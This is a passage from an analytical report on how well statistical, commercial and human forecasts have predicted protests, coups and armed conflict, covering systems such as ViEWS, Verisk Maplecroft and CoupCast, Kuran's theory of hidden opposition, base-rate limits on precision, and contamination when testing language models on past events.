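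Researchers who forecast armed conflict have been more open. ViEWS, an academic system for Africa, published its forecasts from July 2018 and later compared them with events up to December 2019. Hegre (2020) reports that it performed well compared with earlier tests on 2015–2017. For the following years, it forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, among other things. Such forecasts are easy to get right, so the overall score doesn't show how well ViEWS would predict a new war, and it doesn't measure accuracy on protest.

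Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, concluded that the systems' data and code needed to be easier to obtain. They also found that the systems differed considerably in how they were set up, which makes their scores hard to compare. For example, one system may forecast a month ahead and another a year ahead, and they may define conflict differently. The systems largely agreed on which countries were at highest risk, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because systems can agree by drawing on similar data or by identifying wars already under way.

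### Commercial unrest indices

Insurers and multinational companies buy forecasts of unrest from private firms. Verisk Maplecroft, a British risk consultancy, ranks 198 countries in its Civil Unrest Index, one of the best known of these forecasts. The firm's *Escalating unrest, polarisation, economic woes set stage for disruptive 2026* (2025) bases its outlook on the frequency and intensity of protests over the previous 12 months, along with conditions such as inequality, corruption and the conduct of the security forces. It doesn't report how often earlier forecasts were right.

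The index has changed a great deal after major unrest. After mass protests broke out in Chile and Hong Kong in 2019, Chile moved from 91st to 6th place and Hong Kong from 117th to 26th by January 2020, according to Security Magazine's *In 2020, 47 Countries Witness Surge in Civil Unrest* (2020). A year earlier, the index had placed both near the middle of the list. A client who relied on the ranking would have had little reason to worry about Chile, where the unrest caused more than $1 billion in insured losses.

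In the same month, the firm projected that unrest would increase over the next six months in 75 countries, or 38% of those in the index (fDi Intelligence, *Verisk Maplecroft report predicts civil unrest to continue in 2020*, 2020). If unrest is about as likely to rise as to fall in any half-year, about half of all countries would see an increase, so the forecast is useful only if the named countries saw increases more often than the others. Checking this would require the full list and a rule for what counts as an increase. The pandemic began soon afterwards and would have made the result hard to interpret.

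Insurers care most about damage, which is much rarer than protest. In Verisk Maplecroft's data, 10% of protests turn violent and fewer than 1% directly damage private property. If 1% of protests cause damage, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, 14% of its warnings would be correct. Verisk, Verisk Maplecroft's parent company, sells "predictive scores" for strikes, riots and civil commotion. Verisk's *SRCC in 2026* (2026) ranks the United States fifth globally and puts the country's underlying risk at a level similar to early 2020, before the widespread unrest of that year. Readers can't judge that comparison without knowing how many other countries had similar scores in early 2020 and stayed calm.

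Seerist, which sells a monitoring platform, promotes it with cases from Senegal and Sudan. It presents falling stability scores and rising incident counts in Sudan as an effective forecast of a coup. Choosing cases after the event makes almost any indicator look predictive. Sudan's stability was poor for years, so the indicators probably also worsened at times when no coup followed.

### The youth-led protests of 2025 and 2026

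From August 2025, protests led mostly by people in their teens and twenties shook governments in several countries, including Indonesia, Nepal, Madagascar, Morocco and Peru. A benefits package for lawmakers that included a housing allowance of about $3,000 triggered the protests in Indonesia (*Anti-government Generation Z Protests in Asia*). In Nepal, insurers expected losses above $200 million. Protests on this scale in so many countries are a useful test of whether forecasting systems can predict unrest.

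Public forecasts that singled out Nepal, Indonesia or Madagascar before the unrest there are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that no system flagged them, because firms and intelligence agencies keep most of their forecasts private. Public forecasting had also shrunk by then because Machine Learning for Peace had lost its US funding.

Most of the published analysis of Nepal's protests came afterwards. *Understanding the Structural Roots of Nepal's Gen Z Movement*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, argues that early warning has to cover underlying weaknesses as well as immediate signs of conflict. This is a reasonable lesson from Nepal, but the Task Force model already relies on such weaknesses, and they are a poor guide to when unrest will occur.

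The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, compared seven countries that had experienced youth-led protests and warned that Honduras and Côte d'Ivoire had similar characteristics, including young populations and more political rights than is usual in their regions. It said exact prediction was impossible, and its warning applied only if the public blamed the government for corruption or poor services. The forecast is difficult to prove wrong because it gives no date or probability.

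By the autumn of 2026, the protests had reached Western Europe. In October, a protest by French pupils about the state of their schools grew into some of the country's worst riots in modern times, according to *How Gen Z protests have spiralled across the world* (Misra, 2026). *Europe's Gen Z Protest Wave Explained* (Cruz, 2026) reports that a youth movement in Germany mobilised in 34 cities on 31 October. Neither country has an unusually young population, so the profile the Atlantic Council used would not have pointed to them.

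Verisk Maplecroft's outlook, published in late 2025, put both France and Germany among the ten countries at highest risk of unrest over the next 12 months. It is the clearest case of a commercial forecast made before the European protests, and it deserves some credit. The other eight countries were the United States, Spain, Italy, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Mexico, India and Myanmar, and most of the ten are large countries with frequent protests. About 195,000 people had demonstrated in France in early October 2025, shortly before the firm published its ranking, and anti-immigration protests in Germany had drawn more than 100,000. Simply assuming that the largest recent protests would continue would probably have put both countries on the list too. The ranking also did not identify schools as the trigger in France or October as the month when the worst of the unrest would come.

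## Coup forecasts published in advance

Coup forecasts are easier to check than Verisk Maplecroft's ranking of countries by unrest, because a coup attempt has a date and public lists record who tried to seize power and whether they succeeded. But coups are so rare that a forecaster may wait years for enough of them to judge a model.

### Coups and other irregular changes of leader

Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a coup attempt is made by people inside the state and counts whether or not it succeeds. Some forecasters predict a different event. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward 2014), a report for the Political Instability Task Force, forecasts any case in which a leader gains or loses power in breach of the country's rules. These cases include revolutions, assassinations and rebel victories, but not failed coups, because the leader stays in office.

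They counted 45 irregular changes between March 2001 and March 2014. Classic military coups made up about 35% of them and mass protests about 38%. One of the protest cases was the resignation of Romania's prime minister in 2012 during demonstrations against austerity. That resignation falls far short of an adverse regime change as defined in the Task Force's older model.

Some cases are disputed. Powell and Thyne list the fall of Ukraine's president in February 2014 as a coup, but *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017), a post on Beger and Ward's forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, argues that it looked more like a successful protest campaign.

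### How rare coups are

Coup attempts occurred in about 4% of country-years since 1950, but that average overstates the risk in recent decades because coups were much more common during the Cold War. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* found attempts in only 1.2% of country-years from 2010 to 2019. About half of all attempts succeed (245 of 491), so the rate of successful coups is roughly half as high. These totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that coming updates would substantially revise their list.

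For a monthly forecast, the base rate is about a twelfth of the yearly rate. The table shows the precision calculated for a model with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate.

| Unit and period | Share with a coup attempt | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years since 1950 | 4% | 14% |
| Country-years, 2010–2019 | 1.2% | 5% |
| Country-months since 1950 | 0.34% | 1.3% |
| Country-months, 2010–2019 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

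In the last row, about 250 warnings would be needed for each correct one.

### What the models use

Almost every model uses past coups as a predictor. Beger and Ward's 2017 forecasts also used regime type, GDP, infant mortality, the leader's years in office and whether the leader had taken power irregularly. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* reports a study of 150 countries in which the military's influence over the government was more than six times as important as the next most important variable. The military usually has the most influence just after a coup, so this variable may partly reflect the previous coup.

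The 2017 forecasts also took mobile phone and internet use into account, on the reasoning that plotters need to convince everybody they have already won, which is harder when they can't control communication by seizing a broadcasting station. During Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan rallied supporters by video call. But as in the IMF economists' model of unrest, phone use could partly be a proxy for the date. If so, it would have lowered the forecasts for 2020–2022, when coups became more common again.

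Predictive Heuristics left out the size and budget of the army and the number of rival security forces because too many values were missing. Infighting within the army would probably be more useful, but it is hard to measure. The 2017 forecasts also omitted election dates, since a coup can lead to an election. Ghana's 1966 coup led to its 1969 election, so a 1966 model that included the time until the next election would have used a result of the coup it was meant to predict.

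Missing data removed about 30% of the coup attempts since 1960. Many of the gaps were in newly independent countries in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were especially likely.

### Allowing for countries that are never at risk

Beger, Dorff and Ward used split-population duration models, which allow for some countries not being at risk of a coup. An ordinary duration model estimates how the chance of an event changes with the time since the last one, and assumes that every country will eventually have an event. Suppose 160 countries have three coups a year, all among the 40 where a coup is a real possibility. The average risk is 1.9% a year across all 160 but 7.5% across those 40. A model that treats all the countries alike will tend to underestimate the risk in Mali and overestimate it in Sweden.

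A split-population model estimates the probability that a country is in the at-risk group and the chance of an event that month if it is, then multiplies the two to get the forecast. If a country has a 50% chance of being in the at-risk group and would have a 0.6% monthly risk as a member, its forecast is 0.3%. The researchers used slow-moving conditions such as GDP per person for the first estimate and mostly faster-changing measures for the second, including monthly counts of protests and conflict from ICEWS.

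Nobody can observe whether a country is at risk, so the researchers labelled a period of stability "at risk" if it ended in an irregular change and "not at risk" if it was still going when the data ended. Gabon had no irregular change between 2001 and 2014, so this rule would have labelled it "not at risk" in those years, although soldiers overthrew its president in 2023.

The team built seven such models, on themes including finance, protest and the leader's characteristics, and averaged their forecasts. The weights depended on each model's past accuracy and on how much its forecasts differed from the others. A model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries received 68% of the weight and a model of internal conflict 29%. The other five, including a version of the Task Force's main model, shared the remaining 3%.

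### Forecasts of irregular leadership changes

In a test covering May 2012 to March 2014, the combined model had a monthly AUC of 0.84. Its accuracy was 99.2%, but never predicting an irregular change would have given 99.8%. The test included only eight irregular changes, and five of them came within two and a half years of another in the same country.

The report also gives a yearly AUC of 0.96, but this figure combines the 12 monthly forecasts for each year, including those for the months after a change. If a leader fell in March, high forecasts from April to December would have raised the country's score for that year, although they came too late to serve as warnings. At the team's chosen threshold, the model caught about 25% of changes, and about half of its warnings fell within six months of one.

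The live forecast covered April to September 2014. The team delivered it on 8 May, using data up to March, so more than a month of the forecast period had already passed. The Thai army seized power on 22 May. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) reported that Thailand had been fourth on the original list. The published version of the report ranks it fifth, with a probability of 6%.

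Ranking Thailand that high out of 168 countries was a success, though months of protest and a coup in 2006 made it an obvious candidate. The court ruling that removed the prime minister also came the day before the team delivered the report. The original forecast of a 9% risk over six months was about nine times the six-month base rate of about 1%. Beger defended it to a reader as 50 times the base rate, but he used the rate for one month.

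The published list put the probability of an irregular change at 28% for Ukraine and 19% for Bosnia and Herzegovina, and neither country had one in the forecast period. This doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, because those for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, which amounts to a forecast of roughly one irregular change among them.

Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe issuing a new six-month forecast every month during 2015. They cut the delay to between five days and two weeks. They found separate models for each theme easier to maintain than a single large one, because researchers can replace one model without rebuilding the rest. They report high accuracy on data held out of training, but a single year of live forecasts contains too few events to confirm it.

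Predictive Heuristics published the highest-ranked countries in its forecast for January to June 2015, along with an examination of its forecasts for Yemen. Burkina Faso ranked first at 5.8%. It had not been in the top 20 of the 2014 forecast, and protesters forced out its president in October 2014, a month after that forecast period ended. Yemen had ranked third in 2014 at 10%, but it was not in the top seven for early 2015. Houthi rebels forced Yemen's president to resign in January 2015. The team had added data from the 1990s between the two forecasts, so changes to the model may explain part of Yemen's fall in the ranking.

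### Yearly coup forecasts

Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who had worked on the Task Force's model, published coup forecasts every year from 2012 to 2015. Mic's *This Map Shows Where The Next Military Coup Will Likely Happen* describes his 2014 method, which combined two lists of coups and averaged two models that used more than a dozen variables. He expected about 80% of the countries with coup attempts to be in the highest-risk fifth. Thailand, which had a coup in 2014, was tenth on his list, within that fifth. If the fifth contained 32 countries and three of them had attempts, about 9% of the warnings would be correct.

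Beger and Ward continued the series with *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, which named Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad as countries at higher risk. The coup that removed a head of state that year was in Zimbabwe.

Their test on 2007–2016 gave an AUC of 0.81 for coup attempts, and a later version scored the same on 2010–2019. In the later test, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.047, about four times the 0.012 of a model with no skill. Both tests used models trained only on earlier years.

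The probabilities are less reliable than the rankings. Ulfelder gave the United States a 0.15% risk of a coup in 2014, according to The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014), while Beger and Ward gave it 2% for 2017. The actual risk probably did not rise thirteenfold in three years. *Predictive Heuristics* explains that some of its models were sensitive to infant mortality, which is higher in the United States than in other rich democracies. Its models were also trained on data from 1960–2006, when coups were more common, so they probably overestimated the risk in most countries.

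### CoupCast

Each month, CoupCast estimated the risk of a coup against each national leader. Curtis Bell created it at One Earth Future, an American non-profit, and also built REIGN, a data set that One Earth Future describes as covering more than 2,300 leaders in 201 countries, month by month from 1950. *Predicting Regime Change* explains that CoupCast combined a random forest with a group of regression models, which researchers retrained year by year.

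CoupCast put the chance of at least one coup in 2018 at 88%, according to The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?*, and there was none. An 88% forecast should fail about one time in eight, so one miss proves little. For 2019, CoupCast gave an 81% chance of at least one attempt worldwide, and on 7 January junior officers in Gabon tried to seize power. But CoupCast had ranked Gabon 47th in sub-Saharan Africa for coup risk, ahead of only Seychelles and Tanzania, according to The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone*.

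CoupCast usually did better than this. In the same analysis, half of Africa's coup attempts since 1950 took place in countries at or above the 95th percentile of risk. That figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because researchers developed it using many of the same coups.

The researchers also expected coups to keep declining. Instead, five coups succeeded in 2021, more than in any year from 2000 to 2020, according to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback*.

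One Earth Future gave up the project that year, partly because its director had come to doubt that the forecasts could influence policy. The University of Central Florida took it over in December 2021. According to CoupCast's project page, Powell, one of the two people who maintain the coup list, now directs the project, and the team was working towards a relaunch in spring 2025. The page links to estimates only up to August 2021, and apart from a few for 2022, newer public estimates are hard to find.

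### The coups of 2020 to 2026

At least 12 coups succeeded between 2020 and 2025. For each country, the table shows the last forecast that can be found that was published before the coup.

| Coup | Another attempt in the previous five years | Last published forecast found |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | No | 19th for irregular change, mid-2014 |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | No | None |
| Chad, April 2021 | No | CoupCast warning, 2021 |
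| Mali, May 2021 | Yes | CoupCast warning, 2021 |
| Guinea, September 2021 | No | 6th for irregular change, mid-2014 |
| Sudan, October 2021 | Yes | None |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | No | 1st for irregular change, early 2015 |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Yes | 1st for irregular change, early 2015 |
| Niger, July 2023 | Yes | None |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Yes | 47th in sub-Saharan Africa, 2019 |
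| Madagascar, October 2025 | No | None |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Yes | "Relatively high" risk, 2019 |

Most of these forecasts are too old to test. CoupCast's monthly estimates for the coups up to mid-2021 are in the REIGN data files, and Beger and Ward released a ranking for 2020, but published accounts of how Mali or Myanmar ranked are hard to find. For Chad and Mali, *Predicting Regime Change* reports that CoupCast predicted upheavals in 2021 but doesn't give the ranks or the number of other countries it flagged. In *Understanding Coup Risk in Guinea-Bissau*, Powell and Besaw (2019) wrote that the country's 2019 risk was high by world standards but low by its own.

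All ten countries had experienced a coup or attempt before. In half of the 12 cases, the previous attempt was less than five years earlier, so a rule that flagged every country with an attempt in the past five years would have caught six of the 12. There were fewer than two attempts a year in the 2010s, so the rule would have flagged about ten countries at the start of the 2020s. CoupCast's top 5% would also be about ten countries, and it caught about half of Africa's attempts. The periods differ, but the comparison gives no evidence that the model did much better than the rule.

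The rule misses coups that come after a long quiet period, as in Myanmar, whose army had last seized power in 1988. A good model would be most valuable for predicting these coups. Niger's coup attempt in August 2026 was another repeat, the country's third in less than six years.

Some of CoupCast's estimates from 2022 were public, and they show a weakness in how it used election dates. Reyna and Ben Hammou, in *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*, report that Mali's estimated risk peaked in October 2021 and February 2022, probably because the model included elections scheduled for those months, although earlier coups had already led to the cancellation of both. Mali ranked second in the world for coup risk in May 2022, behind Sudan, and first in June, but the region's next successful coup was in Burkina Faso.

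### Rankings, secrecy and timing

Ranking countries by coup risk can be useful even when every country's risk is small. If 80% of coup attempts occur in the highest-risk fifth of countries and the average country has a 1.2% chance of an attempt each year, the average yearly risk is 4.8% in that fifth and 0.3% elsewhere. A foreign ministry can use this sixteenfold difference to decide which embassies need an evacuation plan. But the monthly risk in the top fifth is still only about 0.4%, far too low to justify an evacuation.

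The reader who questioned Beger in 2014 also argued that anyone who read *The Economist* could draw up a similar list of 20 countries. The objection is serious because none of the published tests compares the models with such a list. In their 2017 post, Beger and Ward answered that experts often do poorly when their predictions are scored, and that a model can compare countries that no single expert knows well.

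The timing of a coup is harder to predict than its location because, as Predictive Heuristics points out, slow-moving statistics can't show when one will happen. Reports of friction between the government and its opponents change faster. In one of the team's models, Thailand's risk jumped three months before its 2006 coup and rose again in March 2014. EMBERS predicted protests by searching for public announcements, but forecasters can't do the same for coups because plotters have to hide their plans.

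Leaders also watch for signs of a coup. If they see tension in the army, they can dismiss officers, raise soldiers' pay or move a unit out of the capital. This prevents some of the most predictable coups, so a correct warning of one will look like a false alarm.

Some signs of the coup attempt in Gabon were public. President Ali Bongo fell ill abroad in October 2018, officials kept the details secret, and he looked frail in a New Year's Eve address a week before the attempt. A model built on economic and political records would not have included this information. The plotters were junior officers who admitted that they had little support, and their attempt quickly failed. More than 60% of African coup attempts in low-risk conditions have failed, according to The Conversation, so many of the attempts that models miss are also the least likely to bring down a government.

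## How accurate forecasts could become

Models of coups and instability rank countries by risk fairly well but seldom predict when an event will happen. Better data and methods might fix this, or there might be a limit to what anyone can know in advance. The economist Timur Kuran made the best-known argument for a limit when he tried to explain why some major revolutions surprised almost everybody, including the people who led them.

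### Hidden opposition

In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In early 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

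Kuran argues that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. Open opposition is dangerous when few people take part and becomes safer as more join, so each person has a threshold, the amount of opposition they need to see before joining. Nobody can see other people's thresholds, so a government can look secure even when a minor event could bring it down.

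Suppose ten people live under a government they all dislike. Anna will protest even if nobody else does. Ben will join once one person is protesting, Clara once two are, and so on up to the most cautious person, who needs to see nine. Anna's protest brings out Ben, the two bring out Clara, and soon all ten are on the street. Now suppose Ben needs to see two protesters instead of one. Anna protests alone, nobody follows, and the government survives. The average number of protesters a person needs to see before joining has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so even an excellent opinion poll would probably miss the difference.

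Kuran used a similar example in 1991, when he applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In the version retold in *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* (2011), a Duck of Minerva blog post from the first days of the Egyptian uprising, everybody stays at home until an outside event, such as a bad encounter with the authorities, sends one person into the street.

Kuran's 1989 paper also defines a society's revolutionary potential, a measure of how close it is to revolution. This is the share of people a revolution would win over, minus the rise in the opposition's expected support needed to set it off. If the opposition would end up with 80% support once people expected it to have more than 50%, the potential is 0.3. If everyone would join once people expected it to have more than 20%, the potential is 0.8. In both cases public opposition starts at zero, so a forecaster who relied on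 event data would see no difference between the two countries.

In this model, growing discontent makes a revolution possible but can't start one by itself. People must also come to expect more support for the opposition, or find joining it safer or more rewarding. Infant mortality and similar statistics identify countries at risk but not the year of a crisis, partly because they change slowly and perhaps also because discontent alone isn't enough.

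### What the theory rules out

Kuran chose to study only revolutions that had surprised people, so his cases can't show what share of uprisings come as a surprise. Some of his evidence for hidden opposition comes from accounts people gave after the revolution. He acknowledges in a note that people who served a fallen government have a strong incentive to claim they did so only out of fear. Some Iranians may have changed their minds during 1978 rather than revealing what they had long believed.

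Surprise is also weak evidence that an event was unpredictable, because organisations can overlook information they already have. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* cites an evaluation of the 1994 Rwandan genocide which found that there was ample evidence of what was coming, but that the United Nations had poor structures for collecting and analysing information. However, according to the bibliography site civilresistance.info, the sociologist Charles Kurzman criticised five sets of retrospective explanations for Iran's revolution and argued that it really was unpredictable.

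Kuran's theory mainly rules out forecasts based on what people openly say and do. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he said that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, it would be easy to see an uprising coming. In 1989 he hoped that work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, would soon make it possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He was less hopeful in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). In the same journal symposium, Randall Collins argued that prediction was possible.

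Some of the changes that lower people's thresholds are public. Kuran argues that the French and Iranian revolutions both began after governments relaxed repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to avoid seeming to give in to US pressure on human rights. A model could include changes like these, but it would also need data on the many cases where a government relaxed its controls and survived.

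Searches, private messages and location records might reveal opinions that people hide from pollsters. Searches for banned news could show how many people are discontented, and phone locations could show how many went to an earlier protest. Such data would help most in estimating how far a protest would spread once it had begun. The spread depends on the opinions of many people, so errors about individuals would partly cancel out.

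They would help much less in predicting whether a protest will begin, which depends on a few people like Anna and Ben. Even they may not know what they would do, because it depends on how frightened they are on the day, which records from a calm period can't show. People who suspect that the state reads their messages will also hide their opinions in them. Even good data on opinion would not identify the trigger. As Kuran told Mounk, tens of people had set themselves on fire before Mohammed Bouazizi did so in Tunisia, but a video of Bouazizi's case spread widely and enough Tunisians identified with him for protests to begin.

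### Which protests can be foreseen

The EMBERS team reached a related conclusion from experience. *EMBERS at 4 years* sorts unrest by whether its cause and timing are known beforehand.

| Type | Cause | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Known | Known | A union march with an announced date |
| Recurring | Unknown | Known | Weekly protests in the same plaza by mothers of people who disappeared under military rule |
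| Spontaneous | Known | Unknown | The Brazilian protests of 2013 |
| "Black swan" | Unknown | Unknown | The rise of the Islamic State |

The team expected to forecast planned and recurring protests. To forecast spontaneous ones, a forecaster has to know about the underlying anger and tell which events will set it off. The team left this to future research. It doubted that anyone could forecast the start of a "black swan", but thought models should be able to follow its growth.

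The classification is of limited use before a protest happens. Anger over corruption and poor services became a known cause in Brazil mainly because the protests revealed how many people shared it. The team also says the largest and most significant protests are planned, but its main example of a spontaneous event is the huge Brazilian protests of 2013.

The share of protests in each group also depends on how free people are to organise. Organisers had announced more than three-quarters of the Latin American protests that the EMBERS team checked by hand. Where announcing a protest leads to arrest, organisers have good reason to keep the date secret or tell only people they trust. The same methods would therefore probably do worse in a strict autocracy, where Kuran's argument applies most strongly.

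Schrodt (2017), in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, distinguishes rare events from true black swans. A rare event is unlikely on average but fairly likely under certain conditions, as some rare cancers are in people with a particular mutation. A black swan is unlikely whatever else a forecaster knows. The two are hard to tell apart in advance, because an event can seem like a black swan until somebody finds a variable that predicts it.

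Schrodt uses the Arab Spring to show how much a forecast depends on the explanation the forecaster chooses. If social media caused the uprisings, the next wave was most likely in Africa. If unrest spread between similar countries, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989, Central Asia was more likely. If the uprisings were a black swan, there was no point in modelling them. Sudan had an uprising in 2018–19 and Kazakhstan had mass unrest in January 2022, so later events don't settle which explanation was better.

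### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also alter the event it predicts. Kuran noted that announcing high revolutionary potential might start a revolution, by showing people how many others secretly agree with them, or prevent one, by prompting the government to act. The EMBERS team similarly pointed out that if a government responds to a grievance in time, the organisers may cancel the protest or fewer people may come. Schrodt lists successful prevention among the sources of error that no model can remove.

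If officials prevented protests by acting on a system's warnings, a useful system would look inaccurate, as with coups that leaders head off. Suppose that 100 protests are due to happen and that a system sends 100 warnings, 60 of which would prove correct if nobody acted on them. Its precision and recall would then both be 60%. If officials resolve the grievances behind half of those 60 protests, only 30 warnings come true, so precision falls to 30%. The system warned of 30 of the 70 protests that still take place, so recall falls to 43%. If researchers then retrain the model on these results, it will give the warning signs too little weight.

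The size of this effect depends on who receives the forecasts. EMBERS sent its warnings to MITRE and IARPA in the United States, so they probably changed little in Latin America. Forecasts that a national police force used every day could change a great deal. One remedy is to withhold a random sample of the warnings from officials and score the model only on those. This would measure accuracy fairly, but officials would miss some correct warnings.

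### A limit in the data or in the world

The political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argued in *Science* in 2017 that conflict is inherently hard to predict because history is so complex and the data are limited. Prediction is possible only within a very limited scope, according to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*. That year, Thomas Chadefaux asked how much forecasting error comes from poor models and data, which researchers can gradually improve, and how much comes from aspects of conflict that will always be unpredictable. Hegre, Metternich and colleagues welcomed the debate in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting* (2017).

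The two sources of error are hard to separate. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that missing data, such as the motives of key actors, can make an event look random when it isn't. Kuran's hidden preferences are missing data of this kind. His theory therefore implies that revolutions have causes a perfectly informed observer could see, but that nobody can collect all of the information.

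Schrodt reports that forecasting projects had converged on an AUC of about 0.8 for forecasts six to 24 months ahead, and that few replicable models did better. Later results for onsets are similar or worse. Beger and Ward's coup model scored 0.81, and the model of new armed conflicts by Soltani and colleagues scored 0.68. Accuracy seems to have reached a ceiling, though possibly only for the data these projects share, which are mostly yearly statistics and news reports. If a new kind of data also failed to raise the scores, that would be stronger evidence that the events themselves cannot be predicted much more accurately.

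Even a large rise in AUC would leave most warnings of rare events false. This table assumes that scores for events and for quiet cases follow bell curves of equal width, that the threshold gives both the same error rate, and that instability begins in 1.7% of country-years.

| AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 25% |

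At this threshold, even a model with a nearly perfect ranking would produce three false alarms for every correct warning. A stricter threshold would raise precision but lower recall.

Errors in the records used to score forecasts set a separate limit on accuracy. Schrodt notes that a forecast's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the data's reliability, so data that are 80% reliable limit accuracy to about 90%. In their audit, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between GDELT and MITRE's hand-coded list of protests. If both were equally noisy records of the same protests, even a perfect forecast would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with either. The hand-coded list is probably much more reliable than GDELT, so the limit for forecasts scored against it should be higher.

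### Forecasting competitions

Competitions are a good test of what better methods can achieve, because every team has the same task and many submit forecasts before the events. The ViEWS researchers have organised two on armed conflict. In the first, teams had to forecast by September 2020 how the number of deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Predicting changes is hard because a model gets no credit for forecasting that a war will continue.

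The models predicted these changes better than a baseline, according to *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where several of the organisers work. Even very simple models did well if they took account of where and when violence had recently occurred. PRIO concluded that such changes can be predicted to some extent several months ahead, but that accuracy probably has a limit because conflict is inherently uncertain.

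Entrants in the later competition forecast a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. They did this for every month from July 2024 to June 2025 in 13,110 squares of land in Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 kilometres across. Fewer than 0.4% of squares have any recorded deaths in an average month.

Mittermaier and colleagues, from the Bundeswehr university in Munich, produced the top-ranked forecasts for these squares. Their system first estimates the probability that anybody will be killed in a square, then the number of deaths if somebody is. It combines the two estimates into 1,000 possible outcomes. If the probability is 3%, about 30 of the outcomes have deaths and the rest have none.

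Before the live test, the team ran the system on 2018–2023 and compared it with simple benchmarks. One assumed next year would resemble the last 12 months in the same square, and another also used the neighbouring squares. A third used data from the last 20 years, and a fourth predicted no deaths anywhere. The table compares the team's region-wide model with the benchmark that did best each year. The error measure compares the whole range of forecast outcomes with the actual number of deaths, and lower values are better.

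| Year | Model's error | Best benchmark's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 3.9% |

These gains are small. In 2018 and 2023, predicting no deaths anywhere was almost as good as the best benchmark. Comparing the model with the best benchmark is somewhat unfair, because nobody could have known in advance which benchmark would do best. Against the benchmark that uses neighbouring squares, the improvement ranged from 0.3% to 14%.

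Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the percentages understate the model's value, because nearly all squares are peaceful and easy to get right. They added varying amounts of error to simulated forecasts and found that small differences in the score probably reflect sizable differences in quality. The model also clearly beat the benchmarks in countries and years with some violence. These points are reasonable, but the benchmarks did better in countries without violence, where the main danger is a false alarm.

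The scores for 2021 and 2022 depend almost entirely on a few extremely deadly months. Across the six years, the model's error rose and fell almost exactly with total deaths. The model was better at predicting where people would be killed than when. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its simulations had zero deaths, but many people died there.

Researchers have systematically forecast armed conflict for longer than protest, and wars are easier to forecast than uprisings. If the winning system for armed conflict improves on a simple rule by only a few per cent, forecasters of unarmed uprisings have little reason to expect much larger gains from better algorithms alone.

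### Human forecasters and language models

Human forecasters can use information that no statistical model includes, such as a rumour about a general or the tone of a speech. The largest test of human forecasting that Schrodt describes is the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. It evaluated about 2,000 forecasts on politics and economics, most of them looking six to 12 months ahead. About 90% of the participants did no better than chance. The best, whom the project called superforecasters, were consistently 80% to 85% accurate and stayed accurate for several years, which is evidence of skill rather than luck. Teams of superforecasters did better than individuals. Expert knowledge of a subject improved accuracy by only about 2%.

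Schrodt describes the superforecasters' accuracy as similar to that of the Task Force and ICEWS models. But the superforecasters and the models answered different questions, and the models' 80% comes from tests with very different base rates. The comparison gives some support to the idea of a general ceiling on accuracy, but it can't show whether a person or a model would do better on the same list of countries. It also shows little about skill at forecasting protests and coups, because someone who is good at forecasting elections and trade deals may be no better than others at predicting which police killing will set off mass protests.

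Language models can process far more news than any person, but researchers can't easily test them on past events because the models may have been trained on text written after those events, a problem called contamination. Text from 2025 mentions that Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024, so asking a model trained on it to estimate the chance of her fall tests its memory. Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably fix this, because the information can still affect its estimate. If a model has memorized the answers to 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 70% of the others right, it will score 79% on the test but only 70% on questions about the future.

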